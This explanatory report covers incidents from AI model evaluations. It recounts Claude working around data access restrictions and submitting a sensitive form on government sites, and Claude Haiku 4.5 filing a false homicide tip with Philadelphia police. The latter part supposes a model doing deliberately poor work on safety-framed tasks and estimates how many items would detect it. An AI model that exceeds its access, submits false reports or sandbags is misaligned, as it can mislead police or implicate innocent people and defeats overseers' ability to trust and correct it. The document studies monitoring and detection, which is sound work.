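### A false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, some of them on US government agency websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said that those it had identified had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

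In one case, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (KYW Newsradio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was testing how the model interacted with randomly selected websites when the model came across a Philadelphia police site that collects tips. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Both articles date the tip to 18 July, but *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (PhillyVoice, 2026) gives 28 July.

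Police said Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and they called the roughly two-month delay in notifying them "unacceptable". The tip probably misled nobody because it had gone to a spam folder, but the spam filter was not a safeguard for Anthropic's tests. If a detective had read the tip the next morning, it could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person long before Anthropic discovered it.

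The complaint also shows why the developer's estimate of harm is a poor guide to how fast it should report. Anthropic could see from its records that a model had submitted a form, but only the police could tell whether anyone had acted on it. If Anthropic had notified them quickly, they could have checked.

The classifier announced in August looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It was not designed for cases like this one, where the test apparently used real websites on purpose. The September search could also have missed milder incidents like this one, even if it correctly found no others as severe as the break-ins.

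*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit is set in advance, so it does not depend on a reviewer recognising which of a model's many ordinary-looking actions is sensitive. However, it makes the tests less realistic, and they may reveal less about how models behave on the open web.

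### A failure that single records may not reveal

Anyone who reads the right transcript can see a break-in. Deliberately poor work can be much harder to identify, because a capable model also fails at difficult tasks when it is trying its best.

Suppose a developer suspects that a model does worse work when a task is presented as safety research. The developer gives the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing.

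Reading individual records would be a weak check here. Out of 100 items, the model leaves 90 unfinished under the safety framing and 84 under the other, so the framing accounts for only six of the 90 failures. A reviewer who opened one of these records would usually see a failure that would have happened anyway. An open refusal would be far easier to oversee, because staff would know at once that the work was not done.

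Comparing groups avoids this problem, but researchers would need roughly 490 items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. They would need more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Delay harms this kind of review less than it harms a search for break-ins, because researchers can repeat the matched tasks months later if they still have the model. But decisions that colleagues have already based on the poor work are harder to repair. A comparison also reveals only the differences that someone thinks to test, so a model that did equally poor work under both framings would show no gap.
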